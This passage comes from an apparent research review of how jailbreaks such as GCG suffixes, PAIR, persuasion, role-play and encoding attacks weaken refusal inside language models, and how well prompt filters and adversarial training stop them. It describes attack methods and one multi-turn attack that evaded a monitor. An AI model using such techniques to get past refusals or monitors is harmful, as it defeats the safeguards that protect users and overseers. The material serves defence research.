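A better control is to remove the refusal component from the jailbreak vector before subtracting what remains. Ball and colleagues did something close to this. They computed a harmfulness vector by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites, then removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lay along it.

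Although they call this a harmfulness vector, adding it made models refuse harmless requests, including one for online gardening communities. Subtracting it should therefore remove at least part of the refusal component. The table shows how many of the previously successful attacks still worked after each vector was subtracted.

| Model | Random vector | GCG vector | GCG vector without harmfulness |
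|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 0% | 47% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 0% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0% | 6% |

On the Vicuna models, most of the GCG vector's advantage over the random vector disappeared. Much of the vector's effect there seems to come from restoring refusal, as in the three-coordinate example. On Qwen, nearly all of the advantage remained, so the GCG vector must contain something besides refusal that matters for other attacks.

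The similarities between the vectors also suggest that they share another component. In the three-coordinate example, removing refusal would leave (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which have a similarity of zero. In the real models, removing the harmfulness component reduced the similarities only slightly.

This extra component could be a part of refusal that the procedure missed. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction may not capture everything related to harm, and Joad and colleagues found several distinct refusal directions. Alternatively, the vectors may partly represent the presence of extra text, because most of the attacks add instructions or a suffix to a plain question, and each vector compares the prompt with and without those additions. Two control vectors, one for translating requests into Italian and one for happiness, were less similar to the jailbreak vectors, but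 neither involves adding text around a request. Vectors from failed suffixes, or from harmless requests inside the same role-play scenarios, would be a better test.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who identified separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, give a reason to doubt that Ball and colleagues' vector tracks harmfulness. They examined plain requests that models had handled wrongly, answering harmful ones or refusing harmless ones. The activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's message, but by whether the model refused at the last chat-template token, just before the reply. On Llama 2, the directions computed at these two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

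Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so a refusal alone is not enough to tell which of the two a vector represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

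Ball and colleagues checked their harmfulness vector only by showing that it caused refusals. According to the 2024 version of their study, they computed it at the tag that marks the end of the instruction, close to where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that prompts were grouped by whether the model refused them. Their finding that successful jailbreaks make a prompt seem less harmful to the model may therefore be mostly about refusal. When they recomputed the vector as an average over all the instruction's tokens, the drop in perceived harmfulness shrank on every model except MPT 7B.

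Zhao, Huang and colleagues also applied their two measures to jailbreaks that used optimized suffixes, persuasion or hand-written templates. The refusal signal was low for jailbreaks overall, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some. The attacks look alike in the model's final state before the reply. The difference in the harmfulness signal suggests that they do not all reach that state in the same way.

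The persuasion result is the most informative because the studies of HARC and the safety relay did not measure persuasion. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had worked on Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, flagged 17.8%. In most of these successful attacks, then, Qwen2's activations still resembled those for a harmful request. This fits competing objectives better than the idea that persuasion disguises the request. The classifier would need testing on harmless requests phrased just as persuasively, in case it responds partly to the style.

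The harmfulness signal is also hard to compare across attacks because the user's message ends differently in each. In a suffix attack, the last token of the message is the end of the gibberish, while in a persuasive paraphrase it is part of the appeal or the request itself. Some of the difference between attacks could come from these final words.

### Comparing attacks layer by layer

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues ran GCG and six other attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. They also trained probes at each layer to distinguish harmful requests from harmless rewrites.

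On Llama 2 7B, the probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. This is weak evidence of disguise, since the probes became highly accurate only after about the tenth layer. In the later layers, they continued to classify three attacks as safe: DeepInception, which uses a nested science-fiction scenario; ReNeLLM, which hides the request in a task such as completing a table; and CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request. They classified PAIR and AutoDAN as harmful by the final layers. GCG was harder to classify. In one example, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both leading candidates for the next word in the late layers, with "Sure" ahead.

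He and colleagues interpret a "safe" classification as a sign that the attack has hidden the harm from the model. But their probes used the last token of the prompt, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models encode refusal. The directions of two of the three types of probe also corresponded to words such as "Sure" and "cannot". The probes may therefore show when the model is about to comply, whether or not it has detected the harm.

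He and colleagues next identified the attention heads that contributed most to words of refusal and words of agreement. The table shows their average activity in two of the models, scaled so that 1 is the agreement head's activity on harmless requests and the refusal head's activity on plain harmful requests.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B: agreement | Llama 2 7B: refusal | Vicuna 13B: agreement | Vicuna 13B: refusal |
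|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

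On Llama 2 7B, GCG has almost the same effect as PAIR, a fluent attack, and both heads are fully active under each. The effect of DeepInception, also fluent, is closer to that of a harmless request. On Vicuna 13B, GCG's effect is closer to DeepInception's than to PAIR's. The attacks affect these heads differently, but the differences do not match the division between gibberish and fluent text.

The grouping also depends on the part of the model examined. In the 22nd layer of Llama 2 7B, the processing step after attention pushed the model less towards refusal under GCG, ReNeLLM, DeepInception and CodeChameleon, but still pushed it towards refusal under AutoDAN and GPTFuzz.

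He et al. conclude that all the attacks suppress the parts of the model that produce refusal. But their figures for the main refusal head in Llama 2 7B do not support this for GCG or PAIR. These figures also differ from the finding of Arditi et al. that a GCG suffix sharply reduced the contribution of the main refusal heads in a small Qwen model. A single head may not reflect what happens in the whole network, or GCG may work somewhat differently on the two models.

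Failed attacks could account for some of the refusal activity. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 24% of requests and PAIR on 30%, so averages that include failures would make refusal look stronger than it is in successful attacks. But DeepInception succeeded on only 36%, and its refusal activity was a tenth as high, a gap that failures alone are unlikely to explain.

A jailbreak can also work without suppressing refusal before the reply begins. He et al. describe prompts to which the model first apologised and declined, then gave the harmful answer. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few words and then faded. Measurements taken just before the reply would make such an attack look like a failure.

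All of these results come from observing the heads' activity without changing it. They are evidence that attacks take different routes through the model, but they do not show that any attack depends on a particular head.

### Predicting which attacks will succeed

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the features that predict success for some attacks also predict it for others. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and included the unaltered requests, for 10,800 prompts in all. They ran the prompts on five open models and used an automated grader to label each reply as a success or a failure. They then trained probes to predict the outcome from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could detect more complicated patterns.

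When the training data included every method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods, left each out of the training data in turn, and tested the probes on the omitted method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and accuracy on individual methods was often worse than guessing. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

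A probe can do well on familiar attacks without detecting why any of them works. If one method succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%, a probe that only identifies which method produced the prompt can predict success for the first and failure for the second, and it will be right 90% of the time. But it would have no basis for predicting whether a third method will succeed. The methods in the experiment differed this much on some models, so the poor results on new attacks may partly reflect such a shortcut.

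The probes also had few successful attacks to train on. The median method succeeded on only 2% to 26% of requests, depending on the model. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best method worked on 14% of the 300 requests, or about 42, and the median method on about six. Predictions for new attacks were consistently better on Ministral 8B, which had the highest median success rate. Having more successes to train on could explain this, but so could Ministral's lack of explicit safety training, which Kirch and colleagues report. If attacks exploit different gaps in safety training, they would differ less on a model without that training, and a probe could generalize to new attacks more easily.

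Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models' activations. Steering towards predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and steering the other way reduced it about as much as safety fine-tuning did. The features the probes detected therefore affect the models' behaviour. However, the test used 100 plain harmful requests, so it does not show that different attacks rely on different features. If anything, it is surprising that features learned from a mixture of jailbreaks had so much influence on requests with no jailbreak.

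These results are only indirect evidence about gibberish attacks. GCG was one of the 35 methods, but most of the others are variations on readable instructions or encodings, and the average accuracies combine all the attacks left out of training. Poor transfer between two kinds of fluent attack would therefore lower the average as much as poor transfer between GCG and role-play. Kirch and colleagues also accept that there could be a universal feature that their probes missed.

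### One mechanism or several

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A shift that appears in nearly every attack, including the failures, could produce vectors that stop many attacks and still be of little use for predicting which attacks will succeed.

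The 2024 version of Ball and colleagues' study contains a similar apparent conflict. When they plotted the shift that each jailbreak caused, each kind of attack formed its own cluster. GCG prompts clustered together even though every suffix was different. But they made the plot with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and normally begins by subtracting the average of all the points. That step would remove any shift common to every attack, so the attacks can form separate clusters and still share a large shift.

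Within each kind of attack, successful attempts also seem to weaken refusal more than failed ones. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that the three most successful GCG suffixes on each model sharply reduced the refusal signal, while the three least successful barely reduced it. Yeo and colleagues similarly found that refusal features dropped under fluent paraphrases mainly when the paraphrase succeeded.

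The probes could have missed this pattern because they could use any information in the activations, including signs of which method produced the prompt. A stricter experiment would fix the refusal direction in advance, using plain requests, and measure it under every attack. If one threshold separated successes from failures for both GCG and role-play, that would support a common late step. If each attack needed its own threshold, or no threshold worked for some of them, that would strengthen the case for separate mechanisms. GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 7B would be a good first test, since the main refusal head stayed fully active under both.

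On present evidence, the most plausible way to reconcile the studies is a bottleneck, in which many attacks affect earlier processing in different ways but then weaken refusal in the middle or later layers. This does not explain everything, because some attacks succeed while part of the refusal signal remains strong, and the GCG vector still stopped most attacks on Qwen after Ball and colleagues had removed the harmfulness component.

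These results don't explain why training left the models vulnerable. The jailbreak vectors transferred between attacks that Wei and colleagues attribute to competing objectives and attacks they attribute to mismatched generalization, so the fact that one vector stops two attacks doesn't show that they have the same cause. The comparison also left out Base64 and another encoding, the clearest examples of gaps in safety training. If a vector from GCG could stop those attacks too, it would work even on prompts whose requests most people can't read.

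## What defences, retraining and scale do to each kind of attack

Many defences only screen or alter the prompt, while others retrain the model to refuse attacks by itself. Retraining provides more evidence about why the attacks work, because it changes the model and not just the text it receives.

### What three prompt defences assume

A perplexity filter works only if attacks are improbable text, as GCG strings usually are. According to *Breaking the Assumptions*, earlier work found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. The filter's designers acknowledged that it fails on jailbreaks written by people.

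SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority of the replies. It assumes that an attack is fragile, so that a few changed characters will stop it. If the changes stop the attack in any one copy with probability $\alpha$, the chance that they stop it in at least half of $N$ copies is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

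If the changes have an 80% chance of stopping an attack in a single copy ($\alpha = 0.8$), a vote over ten copies has a 99.4% chance of stopping it, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ that falls to 0.2%. The vote therefore helps only if the changes usually stop the attack in a single copy. In the original tests, GCG's success rate fell below 1% when SmoothLLM altered 10% of the characters. A role-play scenario with that many typos is still readable, so the changes are less likely to stop it.

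Erase-and-Check deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds a 20-token suffix and the defence deletes up to 30 tokens, one of the shortened versions will be exactly the original harmful request. The defence is therefore mathematically guaranteed to catch suffix attacks at least as often as its filter catches plain harmful requests, provided the suffix is short enough for it to delete. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of attack.

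GCG strings fit all three assumptions. They are usually improbable, they come after an intact request, and small edits tend to break them because the search selects each token to work with the others.

### Fluent prompts against the same defences

*Breaking the Assumptions* tested these defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. It used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, with techniques such as role-play, personas and hypothetical scenarios. The table shows the attack success rates, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

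| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 11.5% |

No defence changed the mean success rate by more than two percentage points, but this average is not very informative because four models refused every prompt even without a defence. On Granite and Phi-4, the only models with room for improvement, Erase-and-Check reduced the mean success rate from 40% to 31.5%.

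Some of the other changes are hard to attribute to the defences. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter can block a prompt, but if they let it through unchanged, they should not make a model more willing to answer it. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek under Erase-and-Check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma under the perplexity filter. The perplexity test flagged none of the 3,000 records, but the success rate on Phi-4 still fell from 24% to 11%. A separate rule based on token ratios screened out about 27% of the records, which might explain part of that fall but not the rise on Gemma.

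Random variation between runs is a plausible explanation. If it can move a model's rate by 10 points or more, the 14-point rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM is also weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that random typos undermine refusal. The audit reports that rise as statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but it was the largest in 30 comparisons, and the audit did not correct for multiple comparisons.

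The audit also did not run GCG on the same models, so the contrast with gibberish attacks relies on the published results for each defence. The perplexity filter made no detections, which is still good evidence that it misses fluent jailbreaks.

The filter catches suffixes because they look odd, whether or not that oddness is what defeats refusal, so its success against them is not evidence that the two kinds of attack work differently inside a model. Erase-and-Check is not evidence of this either, because it would remove a short, readable instruction at the end of a prompt as easily as a gibberish suffix.

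### Training against one kind of attack

An early test of whether training against one kind of attack protects against the other came from *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a method called R2D2 along with its collection of harmful requests. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 GCG prompts and goes on optimizing them against the model as it trains. For a prompt $x$, it adds together two losses,

$$-\log\big(1-p(\text{target}\mid x)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad -\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x).$$

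This training makes the model less likely to begin with the agreeable opening that GCG tries to elicit, and more likely to give a fixed refusal. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. The model also resisted every other attack better than Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without this training, but it improved less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR.

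*MixAT* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. It includes the R2D2 model and reports results for training on persuasive paraphrases built from 40 persuasion strategies. A third method, continuous adversarial training, takes a plain harmful request and shifts its token vectors in whatever direction makes a harmful answer most likely. Most of the shifted vectors match no real token, so these inputs are fairly literally off-manifold. The table shows success rates on 40 HarmBench requests.

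| Model | Added training | GCG | Persuasion | PAIR | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| | GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 45% |
| | Shifted vectors | 12.5% | 25% | 55% | 0% |
| | Persuasion | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 47.5% | 45% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| | Shifted vectors | 7.5% | 30% | 70% | 5% |
| | Persuasion | 52.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 40% |
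| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 70% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| | Shifted vectors | 5% | 30% | 72.5% | 2.5% |
| | Persuasion | 67.5% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 70% | 60% | 97.5% | 100% |
| | Shifted vectors | 12.5% | 27.5% | 65% | 0% |
| | Persuasion | 80% | 35% | 92.5% | 100% |

On Zephyr, each attack succeeded far less often after training against it than after training against the other attack, which is a double dissociation. After suffix training, GCG succeeded on 0% of requests (95% confidence interval about 0–9%) and persuasion on 65% (about 50–78%). After persuasion training, GCG succeeded on 55% (about 40–69%) and persuasion on 2.5% (about 0–13%). The intervals for each attack don't overlap, so the differences are too large to attribute to the small sample.

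The HarmBench team trained R2D2 from an earlier base model with its own data and methods, though, so other differences between the two models could contribute to the pattern. GCG also had trouble reaching a low loss against R2D2, so it may have failed partly because its search no longer works well, rather than because no suffix would defeat the model.

The comparison between shifted vectors and persuasion training is better controlled because both methods started from the same models. On Zephyr, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B, shifted vectors again protected better against gibberish and persuasion training protected better against persuasion, although the difference for persuasion on Qwen2.5 14B was only 12 requests against 4. The pattern did not hold on Qwen2.5 32B, where persuasion training did little even against persuasion.

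A difference in general caution would not explain these results. The Llama 3 model trained on shifted vectors was more cautious than the one given persuasion training, answering 48% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 84%. Persuasion still worked 12 times as often on the more cautious model.

### Whether the dividing line is gibberish

Training on shifted vectors greatly weakened GCG on all four models, even though the training included no suffixes. This is some of the best evidence for the off-manifold account, because learning to refuse at points that match no real text evidently helps much more against gibberish than against persuasion and PAIR.

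Hand-written jailbreaks complicate this explanation, because they are fluent, yet training on shifted vectors reduced their success to 5% or less on every model. Like GCG, they usually leave the harmful request in its original words and add text around it, whereas persuasion and PAIR rewrite the request. Training on small shifts around a plain request may therefore teach a model to recognise that request when other text surrounds it, but not when it is reworded.

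The R2D2 results do not fit either division neatly. Suffix training protected Zephyr well against PAIR but much less well against persuasion, although both attacks rewrite the request. HarmBench found weaker protection against PAIR, and with only 40 requests and possibly different versions of the attack, it is hard to know which result is more representative.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, that models with adversarial training remain vulnerable to simple rewrites, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. They attribute this to training that minimises the loss on its own examples but covers too little of the range of prompts that people might write. To address this, they use another model to generate varied and probable prompts, and then add continuous attacks to them. Their diagnosis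 is close to mismatched generalization, and it concerns ordinary text rather than gibberish.

*MixAT* also tests a method of the same name, which combines the two remedies by applying shifted vectors to persuasive paraphrases. After this training, persuasion failed on all 40 requests for all four models, while GCG succeeded on 5% to 22.5%. When GCG prompts made up a tenth of the training examples, GCG's success rate fell to 2.5% on each of the three models trained this way. One model can evidently learn to resist both attacks, but it seems to need examples relevant to each. The training can also make a model refuse many more harmless requests. After the combined training without GCG examples, Llama 3 answered 40% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, down from 98%.

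Safety training on fluent attacks can coincide with greater vulnerability to gibberish. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 4B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in natural language. PAIR's success rate was lower against the trained version (75%, down from 98%), as was that of a set of hand-written templates (83%, down from 86%), but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The paper attributes GCG's higher success rate to a mismatch between the training prompts and the token strings that GCG finds.

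In the same study, other stages of training shifted the success rates of all the attacks in the same direction. The Tulu 3 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, were most robust after supervised fine-tuning. From then to the final stage, success rates rose from 31% to 54% for GCG, from 42% to 79% for PAIR and from 50% to 90% for the templates. A general weakening of refusal would explain this well. Gibberish and fluent attacks can therefore both depend on how strongly a model tends to refuse, and still respond differently to training aimed at one of them.

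### A defence that generalizes to both

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, report results that seem to contradict the retraining experiments. Their defence leaves the model's weights alone and learns to strengthen or weaken the outputs of 20% of its attention heads while it reads the prompt. If a selected head's output is $o$, the defence replaces it with

$$\hat{o} = \alpha\, o,$$

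where $\alpha$ depends on the head's current input and lies between 0.2 and 5. Changing $\alpha$ can make a head count for more or less, but cannot change the direction of its output.

They trained separate versions, each on 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful prompts of one kind. They then tested each version against nine attacks, using 235 new prompts per attack. The table gives the share of prompts the models did not reject, averaged across five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

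| Harmful training examples | GCG | Hand-written | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.5% | 42.8% | 51.1% |
| Plain requests | 4.4% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| GCG prompts | 1.9% | 6.3% | 7.7% |

Training on hand-written jailbreaks protected the models against GCG almost as well as training on GCG did. Training on plain harmful requests also made every attack much less successful, even though those requests contained no jailbreaks. The defended models still answered about 98% of ordinary harmless requests.

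These results are much closer to the one-way pattern than to a double dissociation. Training on GCG prompts was slightly less effective at stopping fluent attacks, but a single tendency to refuse, strengthened by different amounts, could explain nearly all of the table.

The protection also held, at least partly, against attacks designed for the defended models. Obidov and colleagues ran new GCG and PAIR searches against the version trained on plain requests. GCG's average success rate was 11.1% and PAIR's was 18.5%, each a little over a third of its rate without the defence.

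The two sets of experiments may conflict less than they appear to. Retraining a model's weights can teach it to associate one particular style of attack with refusal. AttentionSwitch learns only around 10,000 numbers from very few examples and can only turn existing parts of the model up or down, so it may have to work by strengthening whatever already produces refusal. If gibberish and fluent attacks weaken the same refusal process in different ways, narrow retraining could counter one of those ways, while AttentionSwitch could strengthen the process itself.

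This is the bottleneck hypothesis, but Obidov and colleagues did not test it directly. They did not show that the selected heads act late in the network or carry a refusal signal. Their nine attacks also did not include persuasive paraphrases, which differed most clearly from GCG in the retraining experiments. HARC did protect against persuasion, but its tests did not include GCG.

Other recent training methods have held up well against attackers that adapt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* describes training a model to keep its activations similar whether or not a jailbreak surrounds a request. This cut the success rate of an attacker trained against each model from 94% to 1% on gpt-oss-20b and from 100% to 0% on Qwen3 8B. The results don't separate gibberish prompts from fluent ones, so they don't show whether the defence closes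 one weakness or two.

### Model size and the cost of an attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether larger models resist the two kinds of attack equally. They ran GCG, PAIR and hand-written templates on three sizes of Qwen2.5. The templates came from the 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues and included role-play and Base64. To compare attacks that work very differently, they measured the computation each one needed in trillions of arithmetic operations.

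| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Template success | GCG operations to reach 50% | PAIR operations to reach 50% | Template operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% | 400 | 39 | 23 |

GCG needed 20 times as many resources to reach a 50% success rate on the largest model as on the smallest, while PAIR needed 2.5 times as many and templates 2.8 times. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that scale protects much better against GCG than against PAIR or templates.

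Most of this difference, however, comes from how compute is counted. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and each GCG step needs the equivalent of about 131 such runs. A model 15 times as large therefore needs about 15 times as much compute per step, even if it is no harder to fool. Any additional searching accounts for the remaining increase of about a third. A template attack runs the target model only once per try, and its compute also includes a judge model whose size stays the same, so its total rises much more slowly as the target grows.

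The success rates are better evidence, since GCG's fell by 26 percentage points and the others' barely changed. But each attack ran for at most ten steps, whereas the GCG attacks in *MixAT* ran for 500. A rough calculation from the costs suggests that GCG reached 50% after about two steps per request, so many of these successes involved hardly any optimization. They may reflect how readily the models answered slightly altered requests more than the effect of a well-optimized suffix.

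PAIR's steady success also depends on the model that writes the prompts. Ehghaghi and colleagues' attacker, Qwen2.5 7B, was at least as large as every target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A larger model may therefore look robust to fluent attacks only because the model writing them was too weak.

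Broader comparisons give little reason to think that size alone protects a model. *HarmBench* found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but large differences between families. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, though it studied classification tasks rather than harmful requests to chat models. It also found that larger models needed fewer examples, but more computation, to benefit from adversarial training. Size may therefore help a model learn from safety training more than it helps the model resist attacks without that training.

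Fluent attacks seem to need less computation than gibberish attacks. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four kinds of attack by the computation they used, and fitted curves in which success rises with computation and then levels off. Methods that rewrite prompts tended to achieve more with the same computation than methods based on optimization. When both started from the same point, rewriting also made more progress towards a successful prompt.

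This difference in search efficiency does not show that the attacks exploit different weaknesses. A language model proposing revisions can use what it learned about language in training, while GCG has to test many token swaps to find one that helps, so the two could find the same weakness after very different amounts of search.

### Which attacks still work on recent open models

GCG does much worse than fluent attacks on some newer models, even without a defence. In the AttentionSwitch experiments, undefended Gemma 3 27B failed to reject 8.5% of GCG prompts, compared with 31.5% of hand-written jailbreaks and 42.1% of PAIR prompts. The gaps were smaller on the older OpenChat 3.5, where GCG (64.7%) did better than hand-written jailbreaks (51.1%) but slightly worse than PAIR (69.8%). Developers may have become better at stopping GCG's suffixes, or a fixed amount of searching may no longer be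 enough to find good ones.

Among fluent attacks, those that hide or divide the request are still a problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared five families of attack on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Attacks that obscure the request had the highest overall success rate and worked at least sometimes on every model. Size again did not predict robustness, and the ranking of the models depended on how success was judged.

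A model that refuses well-known prompts can still fail against other fluent attacks. The four models that refused all 100 single-turn prompts in *Breaking the Assumptions* gave harmful answers in 5% to 76% of conversations when the attacker split a request across four turns, even with a monitor in place. DeepSeek-R1 went from the joint lowest rate of harmful answers to the highest. Across all six models, the monitor missed 88% of the successful attacks because each message looked harmless on its own.

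These results apply to open models that people can run on their own computers. Commercial services often add moderation and abuse detection around the model, which could stop either kind of attack without making the model itself better at refusing.
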